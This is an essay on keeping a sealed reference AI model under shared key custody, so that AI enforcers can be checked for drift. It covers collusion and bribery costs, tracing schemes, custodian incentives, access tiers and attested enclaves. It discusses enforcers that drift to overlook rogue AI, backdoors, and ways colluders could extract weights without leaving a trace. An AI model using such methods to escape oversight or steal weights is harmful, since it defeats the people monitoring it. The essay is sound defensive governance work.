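| Rule | Smallest groups that can open | Fewest countries that can block | Chance that losses lock everyone out | Chance that A gets the shares it lacks |
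|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-of-7 | 35 | 4 | 0.019% | 18.5% |
| 4-of-7 with every bloc | 24 | 2 | 0.52% | 0.95% |
| 5-of-7 | 21 | 3 | 0.38% | 1.4% |

The 5-of-7 rule protects against A almost as well as the bloc rule, and it prevents any pair of countries from blocking an opening. However, any three countries can block one, while under the bloc rule only 11 of the 35 possible groups of three can. The 5-of-7 rule also allows A and B to open the model without C. It suits countries that mainly fear obstruction by a pair of allies, but countries that fear two blocs agreeing to open the model without the third need the bloc rule.

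Ordinary key shares cannot enforce the bloc rule, because any four of them work equally well. The custodians can enforce it by nesting one division of the key inside another:

1. They split the file key into four numbers that add up to it. Three of the numbers are random, and the fourth makes the total correct.
2. They divide one of the numbers among all seven countries under a 4-of-7 rule.
3. They give another of the numbers to every member of A, another to every member of B, and the last to every member of C.

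A group needs all four numbers to open the model, so it must contain at least four countries and at least one from each bloc. In the earlier example modulo 17, where the key is 11, the numbers could be 6 for the seven countries together, 9 for A, 14 for B and 16 for C. They add up to 45, which is 11 modulo 17. If all of A and B conspire, they know 6, 9 and 14, which add up to 12 modulo 17. The key is 12 plus C's number, modulo 17. C's number could be anything from 0 to 16, so all 17 possible keys remain equally likely.

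A bloc can also have its own threshold. If A worries that one disloyal member could act for the whole bloc, it can divide its number so that two of its three members must take part. Only 12 of the 24 groups of four could then open the model, and any two members of A could block an opening.

The members of B hold identical copies of B's number, so a leak from either one removes the bloc's veto. A could then open the model with help from one country in C. Alliances also shift, and a country that moved from C to A would take C's number with it. The custodians would then have to re-encrypt the model and divide the new key, and old copies of the model and old shares would still pose the usual risk.

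### What AI proposals leave open

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance: Building the Pause Button* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes international control of decryption keys for a different purpose, to let governments halt the development of dangerously powerful AI. Under one of the proposed measures, model locking, AI chips would encrypt a model's weights during training. The developer could test the model in a secured environment but could not release or move it until an oversight body issued a key. That body might be a national regulator, a treaty organisation or a consortium of safety evaluators. A more advanced version would require several parties to authorise a release together.

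Model locking would not stop a developer from misusing the model internally, as Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge. It would also need new or adapted chips, for which they cite an estimate of one to five years of research. For a related secure processor, they suggest an open-source design that all parties can check is sound. This would make a repeat of the Crypto AG case harder, but a published design doesn't prove that a factory followed it when making a particular chip.

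The account of model locking does not specify how many parties would hold keys, how many would have to agree, who would appoint them, or what would happen if they disagreed or lost a key. It also deals with the release of a new model, whereas the custodians of a reference model have to repeatedly unseal, question and reseal the same model, perhaps for decades.

Two countries that used a stored AI system to enforce a treaty, as in Forethought's scenario, would have to settle the same details, which is harder with only two parties. Only a 2-of-2 threshold prevents either country from acting alone, but it also lets either one block every opening or lock both out by losing its share. Adding a third party that neither country controls would allow a 2-of-3 rule, but the two rivals would have to agree on that party.

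### Deadlock and distrust

Rival governments may block one another so often that the model is never unsealed. The smallpox dispute partly supports this worry. A WHO committee recommended in 1990 that both laboratories destroy the virus by the end of 1993, and WHO's members later set a new date of 30 June 1999. In 2011, the United States and Russia wanted to wait another five years before setting a date. The Moscow Times' *Russia, U.S. Get to Keep Smallpox Stocks* (2011) reports that Iran led the countries that wanted immediate destruction, and that WHO's members postponed the decision for three years. In 2024, they endorsed keeping the virus, with another review due by 2029. A deadlock favours whoever prefers the default, so the disagreement has left the virus in the freezers, as the two host countries wanted.

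A sealed model stays sealed by default. This is acceptable when someone wants to open it for research or commercial gain, because the weights stay safe and the countries can reconsider the request later. It is much less acceptable when the AI enforcers may have changed, because a country that benefits from the change has the strongest reason to refuse. If the enforcers had begun to overlook rogue systems run from B, B's two members could use their veto to block a comparison of the enforcers with the original.

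The countries could discourage refusals by changing the default. When WHO's members approved new smallpox research in 1999, India insisted that all work with the live virus stop at the end of 2002 unless the members voted to continue it. Similarly, the enforcers' authority could lapse unless the custodians had compared them with the original in the past five years. A bloc that refused to open the model would then lose the enforcers as well. This would work only if the bloc wanted to keep them, and a country that wanted to shut them down could easily do so by refusing to open the model. India's deadline also proved easy to remove. In May 2002, WHO's members extended the research indefinitely.

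A country may also refuse to accept any original that a rival's company trained, because the model could contain a backdoor that the seal would not reveal and even a joint audit might miss. Each bloc could instead seal its own original and give the others its fingerprint. The three models would disagree on some questions from the start, so the custodians would have to record how often a new enforcer agreed with each original and then watch for changes. If agreement with A's original fell from 96% to 88% while agreement with the others held steady, investigators would know which answers to examine, though not which model was right. Keeping three originals would also triple the number of openings, each of which could cause a leak.

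Rivals can sometimes maintain a narrow arrangement while their other relations collapse. WHO inspectors visited Russia's Vector laboratory in November 2025, during Russia's war in Ukraine. The United States announced in January 2026 that it had completed its withdrawal from WHO (CDC, *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal*, 2026), yet it admitted the inspectors to the Atlanta laboratory three months later. WHO (2026) found nothing in Atlanta that needed immediate correction. But both countries wanted to keep their smallpox collections, and inspections made that easier to defend. Countries that share a reference model might have less reason to support inspections, because the model could one day produce evidence against them.

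## The custodians' own incentives

Custodians other than governments might also prefer to keep an original sealed. A university, an accounting firm or a charity that holds a key share has a budget, a reputation and patrons it would rather not offend. The calculations so far treat such a body as honest until someone robs, bribes or threatens it. It is safer to assume that each custodian acts in its own interest, and to look for cases where that harms the original.

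| Failure | Why a custodian might do it | Protection goal it harms |
|---|---|---|
| Neglect | Nobody notices a lost share or a skipped check for years | Availability, and integrity if nobody checks the file |
| Secret opening | Four custodians want to use or study the model themselves | Confidentiality |
| Sale of cooperation | A buyer pays for a share, or for a signature on a false report | Confidentiality, or integrity if the report is false |
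| Refusal as leverage | The custodian wants more money, or a concession in another dispute | Availability |
| Capture | The developer or funder pays the bills or offers future work | Any of the three |
| Fear of embarrassment | A comparison could show that the custodians approved unsound enforcers | Availability, and with it the chance to discover drift |

The table is based on reasoning about the custodians' position, but other keyholders have already failed in some of these ways. The cryptographers' association lost a key through carelessness, and in Idaho one official controlled the safes that held every trustee's backup.

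Neglect is probably the most likely failure because it requires no planning or ill will. Suppose that a monthly check costs $500 in staff time and that nobody would discover skipped checks until the next opening, five years away. A custodian who skips the checks and resubmits the same report each month would save $30,000 over that period.

Fear of embarrassment is harder to detect. Suppose the custodians declared the enforcers sound in year five, and in year ten a regulator asks for another comparison. The custodians gain little if the enforcers pass, but a failure will lead people to ask whether the custodians missed the fault five years earlier. Refusing is safer for them, and they have a respectable excuse because every opening exposes the weights to some risk.

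### The price of four custodians

In a simple model, a custodian who cares only about money refuses any bribe for a key share below q × L, where q is the chance that the sale is discovered and L is the loss the custodian would then suffer through a forfeited bond, fines and lost business. If L is $50 million and q is 0.2, the lowest acceptable bribe is $10 million, so a buyer who needs four shares must pay at least $40 million. If better detection raised q to 0.6, that minimum would rise to $120 million.

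*TEE-BFT* (Shamis, Stephenson and Zhou, 2025) analyses a similar decision for cloud companies that host attested machines, and points out that a buyer will choose the members with the least to lose. Suppose the seven custodians would lose $10, $20, $30, $50, $80, $100 and $200 million. At q = 0.2, the buyer pays $22 million for the four with the least to lose, whereas a price based on the average loss of $70 million would be $56 million. Adding a very rich custodian would not raise the price the buyer pays.

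They also assume that colluders who are caught lose the prize as well as paying the penalty. The lowest bribe a custodian would accept is then qL/(1 − q), where q is the chance of being caught and L is the penalty. Bribing four custodians who each stand to lose $50 million would cost a total of $50 million at q = 0.2 or $300 million at q = 0.6. A buyer could avoid the extra cost of forfeiture by paying in a form that no court can recover.

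Nobody has measured q for custodians of this kind. Shamis and colleagues borrow an estimate from Bryant and Eckard (1991), who put a price-fixing cartel's risk of getting caught at 13% to 17% a year. But a cartel has to keep meeting and fixing prices, which creates new evidence every year. Four custodians need to cooperate only once, perhaps for an afternoon, so even 0.2 may be too high.

Shamis and colleagues calculate that three colluding cloud companies could be deterred from attacking a system worth about $1.19 trillion. That figure depends mostly on assuming that each company would lose $135 billion in share value and that the attackers could extract only 6% of the system's value before someone stopped them. But a thief who copies a model's weights gets everything at once, and changing that assumption reduces the figure to about $71 billion. If each colluder would also lose only $50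 million instead of $135 billion, the figure falls to about $26 million.

A rival who could buy four key shares for $40 million would get a leading model for much less than the cost of training one. The most expensive single training run now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, including roughly $500 million for the final training runs of the models it released.

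Revenue gives a higher but less direct figure. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $185 million a day, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), so even $120 million is less than one day's revenue. But a thief would not get the company's customers or its machines. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the same quarter, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

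A sealed model will lose commercial value as better models appear, but it will stay valuable to someone who runs rogue AI systems for as long as the enforcers resemble it, which may be much longer.

Larger bonds would be expensive. To raise the price of four shares to $500 million at q = 0.2, each custodian would have to stand to lose $625 million. All seven would need such a bond, since the buyer chooses whom to approach, which would tie up almost $4.4 billion. If that capital could earn 5% elsewhere, the bonds would cost about $219 million a year. At q = 0.6, they would total about $1.5 billion and cost $73 million a year. Even $50 million bonds would cost $17.5 million a year, far more than the escrow fees, and few universities or charities could post one, so the remaining candidates would mostly be large companies and banks.

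Bonds can therefore make bribery too expensive for ordinary criminals and give a wavering custodian a reason to refuse. They cannot deter a government or rival developer that can easily afford $120 million, and they have little effect on a custodian who acts from conviction or fear. Forfeiting a bond also does not undo the copying of the model.

A buyer may also pay custodians to refuse to unseal the model. *Rational Threshold Cryptosystems* (Yakira, Grayevsky and Asayag, 2019) treats the price of illegal cooperation and the price of blocking legitimate cooperation as separate measures of a system's security. Under a 4-of-7 rule, it takes four custodians to keep the model sealed, the same number as to unseal it. But a bribed refusal looks just like a cautious one, so it is less likely to be exposed. If the chance of exposure is only 5%, four refusals cost $10 million, a quarter of the price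 of four shares.

### Why ordinary key shares leave no evidence

In the small 3-of-5 example, custodians 1, 2 and 3 recover the secret 11, and so do custodians 3, 4 and 5. The number 11 doesn't show which group computed it. The same is true of a stolen file key, so investigators who found it for sale would know only that some group had recovered it.

A share found for sale is also weak evidence of who sold it. *Accountability for Misbehavior in Threshold Decryption via Threshold Traitor Tracing*, by Boneh, Partap and Rotem, points out that a full quorum can usually work out everyone else's share. Custodians 1, 2 and 3 can together calculate that custodians 4 and 5 hold 11 and 9, and could incriminate them by selling those numbers.

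The colluders do not even need to show one another their shares. They can use multiparty computation, which lets several people calculate a joint result while each keeps their own input secret. Mangipudi, Lu and colleagues (2021) warn in *Collusion-Deterrent Threshold Information Escrow* that escrow services with divided keys are vulnerable to early unlocking that nobody can detect.

*Traceable Secret Sharing and Applications* (Goyal, Song and Srinivasan, 2021) aims to create evidence against people who sell their shares of a secret. In its example, a buyer advertises $100 for each share and supplies a program that disguises a share before its holder submits it. Another program recovers the secret from enough disguised shares. With ordinary shares, the sellers run no legal risk, because the dealer who divided the secret knew every share and could have made the same submissions.

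Their remedy gives each share two parts. One contains a secret that only the custodian knows, so a dishonest dealer cannot invent evidence against an honest custodian. The other contains a share of a secret that only the dealer knows, which lets the dealer trace a seller. Tracing produces evidence that a judge can check. The construction requires a threshold of at least four, so a 4-of-7 group could use it.

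Investigators need the buyer's programs and the disguised shares to trace anyone. They might seize these in a raid, buy them later, or have them already because the buyer was their own agent from the start. Auditors could therefore occasionally pose as buyers. Even one such test every few years would raise q, because a custodian who received an offer would have to wonder whether it came from the auditors. The tests would cause some ill feeling among honest custodians, and a lawyer would have to check that they did not amount to entrapment.

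*Traceable Secret Sharing* (Boneh, Partap and Rotem, 2024) developed more efficient versions of the 2021 scheme. *Traceable Secret Sharing Revisited* (Goyal, Jain and Partap, 2025) then showed that sellers could easily build recovery programs that defeat the tracing in all the earlier work, and offered stronger constructions. Custodians who had adopted the 2021 scheme would have had less protection than they believed.

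A more basic limit is that these schemes deal with groups too small to recover the secret alone. Goyal, Song and Srinivasan acknowledge that tracing becomes meaningless once a full quorum cooperates, because the members can recover the secret themselves without submitting anything to a buyer.

The threshold decryption scheme of Boneh, Partap and Rotem can trace members of a full quorum if they sell a decoder, a program that unlocks any message sent to the group. Investigators send the decoder specially made messages and study its output to identify at least one member who helped build it. Sellers can avoid this by keeping the decoder and running an anonymous service that shuts down when it receives a suspicious message. Custodians of a sealed model can avoid tracing more easily. The buyer wants only one file, so the four custodians can unlock the file key once and sell those 32 bytes, which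 carry no trace of their shares. Decoder tracing would help only if the group kept many originals under the same public key.

### Rewarding colluders who report one another

Even if outsiders cannot identify a full quorum, one of its members can, so several schemes pay colluders to report their partners. In the version by Yakira and colleagues, every keyholder leaves a deposit with an automated escrow service. Anyone who proves collusion receives a reward, and all the others lose their deposits. Each colluder then does best by reporting first, which should discourage collusion.

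Collusion among custodians is hard to prove. In *Secret Sharing with Snitching*, Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues (2024) split a secret so that recovering it requires an enormous number of hash calculations. One computer can do these quickly, but they assume that several people who distrust one another cannot do them quickly by multiparty computation. If so, any successful recovery leaves at least one colluder with data that proves to a judge what happened. The scheme also prevents colluders from framing an honest custodian. It fails if one person or organisation controls a full quorum, because nobody in that group has a reason to report. Bormet, Dziembowski and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to colluders who enlist a trusted third party.

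Dziembowski and colleagues had in mind secrets that become public on an agreed date, such as sealed bids, but a reference model would need deposits that last for decades. Each authorised opening would also recover the key, so proof that someone had recovered it would no longer show wrongdoing. The custodians would then have to divide a new key among themselves, which they should do anyway.

*Disincentivize Collusion in Verifiable Secret Sharing*, by Gong, Kate and colleagues, makes no assumption about how custodians collude. Its simplest rule rewards the first person to prove knowledge of the secret and fines everyone else. When any four of seven custodians can recover the secret, this rule deters collusion if at most two are malicious, meaning that they would collude even at a loss. Any group of four then includes at least two who care about money, and the slower of those two to report expects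 a fine. With three malicious custodians, a fourth could join them, report first and collect the reward, while the three innocent custodians paid fines.

Restricting which groups may open the secret can protect innocent people. Gong, Kate and colleagues give an example with seven people in which only seven of the 35 possible groups of three can open it. Any two people belong to exactly one permitted group, so when two colluders report, the judge can identify the third. The restriction has serious drawbacks, because the absence of three particular people can make an opening impossible, whereas an ordinary 3-of-7 rule fails only when five are absent, and a single malicious member can defeat the deterrence.

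Colluders can also make their promises binding by leaving deposits with one another, which they forfeit if they report. In *Breaking Omertà*, Kelkar, Ganesh and colleagues (2025) prove that no reporting scheme is unconditionally secure against such groups. But they construct one that needs only a small deposit and still works when the colluders' own deposit is larger by a factor roughly equal to the threshold, which is four for the example model.

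In the bribery model, reporting matters because one colluder who reports the sale exposes all four. Suppose outsiders have a 20% chance of discovering a sale, and each of a seller's three partners independently has a 20% chance of reporting it. The seller's risk of exposure is then 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, and the price of four shares rises from $40 million to about $118 million. A clever buyer would look for four custodians who trust one another, because the chance that any of them would report might be close to zero. The mathematical proofs behind these schemes cannot show how often real partners betray one another.

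### Custodians who hold back their shares

Self-interest can also prevent an authorised opening. *Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation* (Halpern and Teague, 2004) considers people who all want to learn a secret but would prefer that fewer of the others learn it. Suppose four of seven shares are needed to recover the secret, and all seven custodians are meant to send their shares to one another at the same moment. A custodian learns the secret if at least three others send their shares, whether or not the custodian sends one. If exactly three others send, holding back keeps the secret from those three. Sending is therefore never better for the custodian and is sometimes worse, so nobody sends.

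Adding a fixed number of rounds does not help. Nobody has a reason to send a share in the last round, so nobody can gain by cooperating in the round before it, and the same reasoning works back to the start. Halpern and Teague's solution is to make the last round unpredictable. For three people who must all take part, it works roughly like this:

1. An issuer gives each person a fresh share of the secret.
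2. Each person privately tosses a coin that lands heads with probability α.
3. By exchanging disguised messages, they learn only whether the number of heads is odd.
4. If it is odd, everyone who tossed heads sends their share. With three heads, all of them learn the secret. With one head, only one share goes out and nobody learns it.
5. If nobody has cheated and the secret is still hidden, they start again with new shares.

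A person who tosses heads in an odd round doesn't know whether the others also did. If α, the probability of heads, is one quarter, someone who then withholds their share has only a one in ten chance of learning the secret alone. Otherwise the others notice the missing share and stop for good. Lowering α makes cheating less likely to succeed but lengthens the procedure, which takes an expected 5/α³ steps, or 320 when α is one quarter.

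This method needs an issuer who can keep producing new shares, but the model's custodians have deliberately erased every complete copy of the key. A simpler remedy is for the attested machine to release its answers to all the custodians at once, so that nobody can learn the result alone. Halpern and Teague also prove that their kind of solution is impossible when exactly two people must both take part, so two countries that share a treaty model under a 2-of-2 rule should not expect an exchange of shares to solve the problem.

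*Fairness with an Honest Minority and a Rational Majority* (Ong, Parkes and colleagues, 2008) gives a procedure that needs only two rounds if there is a small honest minority among many self-interested holders. Seven custodians are not many, but the result is a reason to reserve some seats for people with nothing to gain from the outcome.

All of this assumes that everyone wants to learn the secret. A custodian who fears embarrassment would prefer that nobody learned it, and no protocol for exchanging shares changes that preference.

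### Changing what the custodians want

Institutional rules can address some of the custodians' motives that cryptography does not. Nobody has tried these rules on a sealed model, so the case for them is based on argument and arithmetic.

Custodians who want different things are less likely to collude. The seven could include a regulator, a rival developer, an insurer of hospitals that rely on the enforcers, and a civil liberties group. No single interest should have four seats. A group this mixed would decide more slowly and have more disputes. The rival developer would also have more use for stolen weights than any other member.

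**Fixed terms and rotation.** If each custodian serves a single seven-year term and one leaves every year, only two of those who took part in a comparison will still be serving five years later, too few to block the next one to protect their reputations. A ban on reappointment also removes the need to please whoever would control renewals, though a custodian may still hope for a job with the developer afterwards. But over thirty years, about 37 organisations would hold a share, rather than seven. Each has to be vetted and trained, and the shares have to be refreshed whenever one leaves.

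A developer that appoints the custodians can choose friendly ones, and selecting them by public lot makes this harder. Suppose seven are drawn from a pool of 30 qualified organisations, six of which the developer has secretly captured. The chance that captured organisations form a majority is about 1.6%. If all seven were redrawn every year, the chance of this happening at least once in thirty years would be about 38%, so frequent draws remove most of the protection. A draw may also pick organisations that are less competent than the best candidates, and whoever controls admission to the pool can still influence the result.

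**Endowment.** If each custodian needs $200,000 a year for staff, a secure room and audits, the group needs $1.4 million a year. A fund that can safely pay out 3% a year would have to start with about $47 million. As with prepaid escrow fees, the developer could no longer threaten to cut the custodians' budget. However, the fund's managers become a new target for capture, and custodians with a guaranteed income have less reason to work hard. The fund could withhold part of each year's money until an outside auditor confirms that the custodian did the required checks.

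A custodian who refuses during an opening need not explain why on the spot, since someone might have threatened them. They could instead give an auditor a written reason within 30 days, which the auditor would publish once it is safe. Repeated vague refusals would then become visible, and a custodian who used refusals to bargain for money would have to invent a more convincing reason each time. But outsiders would learn from the published reasons whom to lobby or intimidate, and a timid custodian may agree to an unwise opening to avoid criticism.

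**Rehearsed openings.** A yearly rehearsal with a harmless model would expose missing equipment and forgotten skills. At the earlier estimate of 40 person-days and $1,000 a day, thirty rehearsals would cost $1.2 million. If the custodians use joint decryption, they can test their shares without exposing any weights by decrypting a harmless message encrypted with the real public key. Shamir's plain scheme does not allow this test because it rebuilds the key. If the five-yearly openings took place on fixed dates and always included a comparison, an opening would be less of an accusation, so custodians would have less reason to resist one. However, frequent practice may lead custodians to approve requests out of habit, including one that somebody has slipped in among the rehearsals.

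## Who may unseal the model, and for what

A custodian who agrees to "unseal" the model could be agreeing to a short list of test questions or to the permanent loss of the weights. People may want five different things from the original, and the risk rises from each to the next:

1. Proof that the file exists, from a random remote check.
2. A rehash of the whole encrypted file in front of a witness.
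3. Fixed tests. The custodians open the model, a machine asks it questions chosen in advance, and only the scores leave the room.
4. Open-ended questioning. Investigators write new questions, tell the model about new circumstances and read its answers.
5. Release. Someone leaves with a readable copy of the weights.

The proof and the rehash do not unseal anything, because neither needs a key share. They should still come first in any dispute, since they take little effort and may settle it.

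Far less information leaves the room in a score than in the full text of the model's answers. Suppose the model answers 1,000 questions. A single score from 0 to 1,000 carries about 10 bits, while the full text, at 500 tokens per answer, carries at most about a megabyte. The weights take up 2 terabytes, so it would take nearly two million such sessions to carry them out as text. The answers are still risky because they could contain dangerous instructions, show criminals what the model overlooks, or help someone train an imitation.

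Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, reached a similar order after workshops and consultations with 39 experts. They rate asking a model questions among the least risky kinds of access and changing its weights as the most risky, but they found that every kind carries some risk. Even for questioning, they rate the risk that someone will find a way around the model's safeguards as high. The ratings are indicative and concern outside evaluators of commercial models, not regulators or custodians.

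The rules below are untried proposals. They build on the draft escrow terms, under which a three-member panel decides each request.

| | Who may ask | Who approves | Who operates | Who watches | Delay | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | Anyone | Nobody | The holder | Anyone | None | The proof |
| Rehash | The regulator, any custodian, the developer, the enforcers' operators | An outside auditor | The holder | A witness chosen by the auditor | Two days | The fingerprint and the witness's report |
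| Fixed tests | The same people, and the enforcers | A majority of the panel, then four custodians | An independent technical team | The auditor and outside witnesses | 30 days, or two in an emergency | The request, the software and the scores |
| Open-ended questioning | The regulator or any custodian | A majority of the panel, then four custodians | The same team | The auditor, witnesses and a specialist who reads every answer | 30 days | The request, the briefings and a summary of the answers |
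| Release | The regulator | The whole panel, six custodians, the developer and a court | The same team | Two auditors from different firms | 180 days | The request, the recipient and the reasons |

Anyone should be able to demand proof that the file exists, because the proof reveals nothing useful about the model. The holder could avoid having to answer too many demands by answering one question a day, generated from a public lottery draw that nobody can predict.

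A rehash brings people close to the drive, so it needs a witness. Two days are enough to find one, but leave a dishonest holder little time to replace a missing file. Tests cannot replace a rehash. Microsoft and NVIDIA write, in a paper described in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), that no amount of behavioural testing establishes what a file is, only how it behaves.

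Fixed tests need the panel, four custodians and a month's notice because opening the model puts the weights at risk. The scores also need some care because, as Hurel and colleagues point out, evaluation results can reveal a model's known weaknesses. The auditor could publish the overall score at once and withhold the score for a weak category until the operators fix the fault, but for no more than 90 days. Without that deadline, the operators could keep a bad result secret by never fixing anything.

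Open-ended questioning has no emergency route because someone has to check the questions, and a hurried investigator could easily ask a leading one. The panel should also limit how many answers leave the room.

Releasing the weights needs the strictest rule because it is irreversible, and no comparison requires it. Auditors who want to search the weights for a backdoor can bring their tools to the machine that holds them, though they should need the same approvals as for a release, since they would be working directly with the weights.

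Any four shares open the file, so a rule that release needs six custodians works only if the custodians follow it. To help enforce the rule, the custodians' devices can be set to work only when the machine is running the program approved for that request. The program for fixed tests would be unable to output weights. However, four custodians who conspired could still open the file with other devices.

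### Asking for a comparison and deciding on it

The enforcers, their operators and the developer should be able to request fixed tests because they may be the first to detect a fault. A false alarm at this stage takes up only the panel's time. An enforcer's request could be sent automatically whenever its verdict on a case differs from that of a freshly reset copy. A fleet of thousands might send thousands of requests about one fault, so the panel would group them by cause.

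No enforcer, operator or developer should decide alone whether to unseal the model and for what purpose. An enforcer that has drifted may fail to detect a problem, or may request tests only on subjects where it still performs well. Someone who had taken control of an enforcer could use it to force an unsealing and attack the machine while the weights were readable. The operators want their fleet cleared quickly after a complaint, so they have a reason to choose easy questions. The developer might want to show that its product was sound when it was released, or to hide that it was not.

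The case for giving the developer a veto is serious. The developer paid for the model and would lose the most if it leaked. It also knows which questions could draw out dangerous answers and which settings would make the model perform worse than it can. Without a veto, the developer might refuse to deposit an original, leaving nothing to compare the enforcers with.

Developers can already veto most outside testing of their models. Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic declined to let Britain's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. A company may have good reasons for this, but outsiders then have to accept its word about the model. A reference model is most useful when people doubt the developer's word, and a veto would let the developer keep the model sealed even then.

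A narrower right would meet most of the developer's concerns. The developer could see the test software and the general subjects of the questions, but not the questions themselves, and object within ten days to a particular setting or subject. The panel would have to answer each objection in writing. The developer could not block the whole comparison, but it would keep a full veto over release, because its interest in secrecy there protects everyone. If the developer no longer existed, the trust that owns the drives would hold that veto. To stop developers from opting out of the scheme, the law could require a deposited original before anyone deploys an enforcer.

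### Running the model without handing it over

Fixed tests and questioning both need a machine that can use the weights without giving them to anyone. An attested machine does this with a processor that has secret numbers burned in at the factory. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains that the chip derives a signing key from these numbers, and that the manufacturer publishes certificates so that anyone can recognise a genuine chip's signature. Each time the protected area (the enclave) starts, the chip also creates a temporary key to encrypt everything the enclave keeps in memory.

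NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes how such a machine obtains the key to a commercial model. Adapted to seven custodians, the procedure would run as follows:

1. The technical team starts the machine. Each layer of software computes the hash of the next layer before handing over control, so the hashes cover everything from the basic firmware to the test program.
2. Each custodian's device sends the machine a new random number.
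3. The chip signs a report that contains the hashes, the random numbers and a temporary public key that the machine has just made.
4. Each device checks the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with those in the public log. It also looks for its own random number, which shows that nobody is replaying an old report.
5. If everything matches, the device does its part of the joint decryption and locks the result with the machine's temporary public key. If anything differs, it sends nothing.
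6. The machine combines four results, recovers the file key, decrypts the model in protected memory and runs the approved questions.
7. After the custodians have resealed the model, the team shuts the machine down. The chip destroys its memory key, so anything left in memory is unreadable.

In NVIDIA's version, a single authority checks the report and releases the key. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists a compromised administrator at that authority among the dangers the design does not stop. Requiring four custodians to check the report separately removes this weak point, unless they all use the same checking software.

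The hashes are useful only if the custodians know which software produces them. Trask and colleagues recommend reproducible builds, which means that anyone who compiles the public source code gets the same program, bit for bit. One honest person who gets a different hash can expose a substitute. The lowest layers of the chip's software are closed, so the custodians have to trust the manufacturer about them.

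A log should record each attestation and each release of the key. NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* calls for such records to leave out the questions, answers, weights and keys, which makes them suitable for publication.

NVIDIA warns that the design does not protect against malicious software supplied by the model's provider, faults in the program that runs the model, or side channels. Whoever runs the machine can still switch it off. The developer of a reference model may be under suspicion, so it should not be the only one to write or review the software used in an opening. The final erasure clears only one machine and does not prove that nobody copied the weights earlier.

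Physical attacks are the most awkward problem. Researchers have shown that people with access to the hardware can defeat some of these protections. An attacker who extracts a chip's signing key can use it to make false reports that look like true ones. The custodians therefore need to guard the machine as carefully as the drive, from purchase to destruction. Those present at an opening can connect their devices to the machine by cable, so they at least know which machine their devices are responding to. A custodian who takes part from abroad can't be sure of this.

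### Three tests of the method

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 trial by OpenMined, the UK institute and Anthropic that mainly tested whether two organisations could agree on a computation. Each side first published a mock version of its asset, with the right format but invented contents. A researcher used these to write the test program. Both sides reviewed, approved and signed the program before sending the real model and questions to the enclave over an encrypted connection. Once the researcher had the results, the enclave shut down and erased what remained.

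With everyone on one call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. People spent most of that time reaching agreement. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. The test used GPT-2, a small model, and only five rows of data, so the timings are a poor guide to how long a model with a trillion weights would take.

A 2026 pilot used assets that both sides wanted to protect. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced on 27 August that outside evaluators had tested one of Google's Gemini models without seeing its weights, and that Google could not see their questions. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the 2024 trial had not reached this milestone. One set of questions came from a reserve that no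 model had ever processed. The only special power of the party that started the enclave was to turn it off.

Trask, Messing and colleagues acknowledge that some of Google's code remained closed to inspection, which the evaluator accepted, and that outsiders could not reproduce the individual builds of the operating system. They also acknowledge that Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report, although Google owned both the model and the cloud. This arrangement may be tolerable between partners, but for a reference model it would give the developer control over the evidence about its own product.

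The pilot also ran on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. The example model would need 25 such GPUs just to hold its weights. Trask, Messing and colleagues name clusters of protected machines as their next step. According to the account of the 2024 trial, the timing of messages between GPUs in a large cluster could leak information about the model.

In both trials, every party could refuse. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* notes that OpenMined's system had so far let model owners reject any research question, and suggests legislation for cases where they refuse important research. The trials are therefore evidence that willing parties can share control of a computation, but not that the method works against a developer that wants to obstruct it.

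In September 2026, the company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, a standard for releasing decryption keys. A model's builder signs a list of conditions, and the weights stay encrypted until a customer's machine proves that it meets them. According to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, OPAQUE ran this process on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel servers.

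The standard comes with a public set of 91 checks. Passing them shows that the code follows the protocol, for instance by withholding the key when the evidence doesn't match. The checks use made-up certificates and don't verify GPU signatures, so passing them doesn't show whether a particular machine is secure. The public demonstration runs both sides of the exchange in one ordinary program, with a placeholder instead of a real key. Custodians who adopted the standard would have to repeat the tests on the hardware they planned to use. They would also have to change who sets the conditions, because the manifest lets the builder set them.

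### Briefing a model that has missed several years

Fixed tests can use questions that made sense when people approved the model, but a new dispute may depend on later events. A model restarted after six years has no information about the laws, chips and attacks that appeared in the meantime, so someone has to summarize them for it. Whoever writes that summary can steer the model's verdict without changing its weights.

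Two accurate summaries of the same case may lead the model to different answers. Suppose the question is whether an enforcer should have blocked a program that copied itself to another server. One summary might begin with a hospital that lost its appointment system when the enforcer stepped in, and another with a gang that disguised its programs as hospital backups.

The remedy in Forethought's essay on lock-in is to brief several copies of a model differently and let them compare their conclusions. The copies also get the evidence and arguments in different orders, and some advise on how to brief the others. For a sealed model, these copies can be separate runs on one machine, so nobody needs to make another copy of the file.

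The essay also suggests how to tell a reasonable response to new facts from corrupted judgement. A less-informed copy could read a faithful summary of a better-informed copy's reasoning. If the less-informed copy is confident that the other has broken a rule that was never meant to be broken, something has probably gone wrong. Another warning sign is a verdict that changes with the order of the arguments when the copies agree that the order should not matter.

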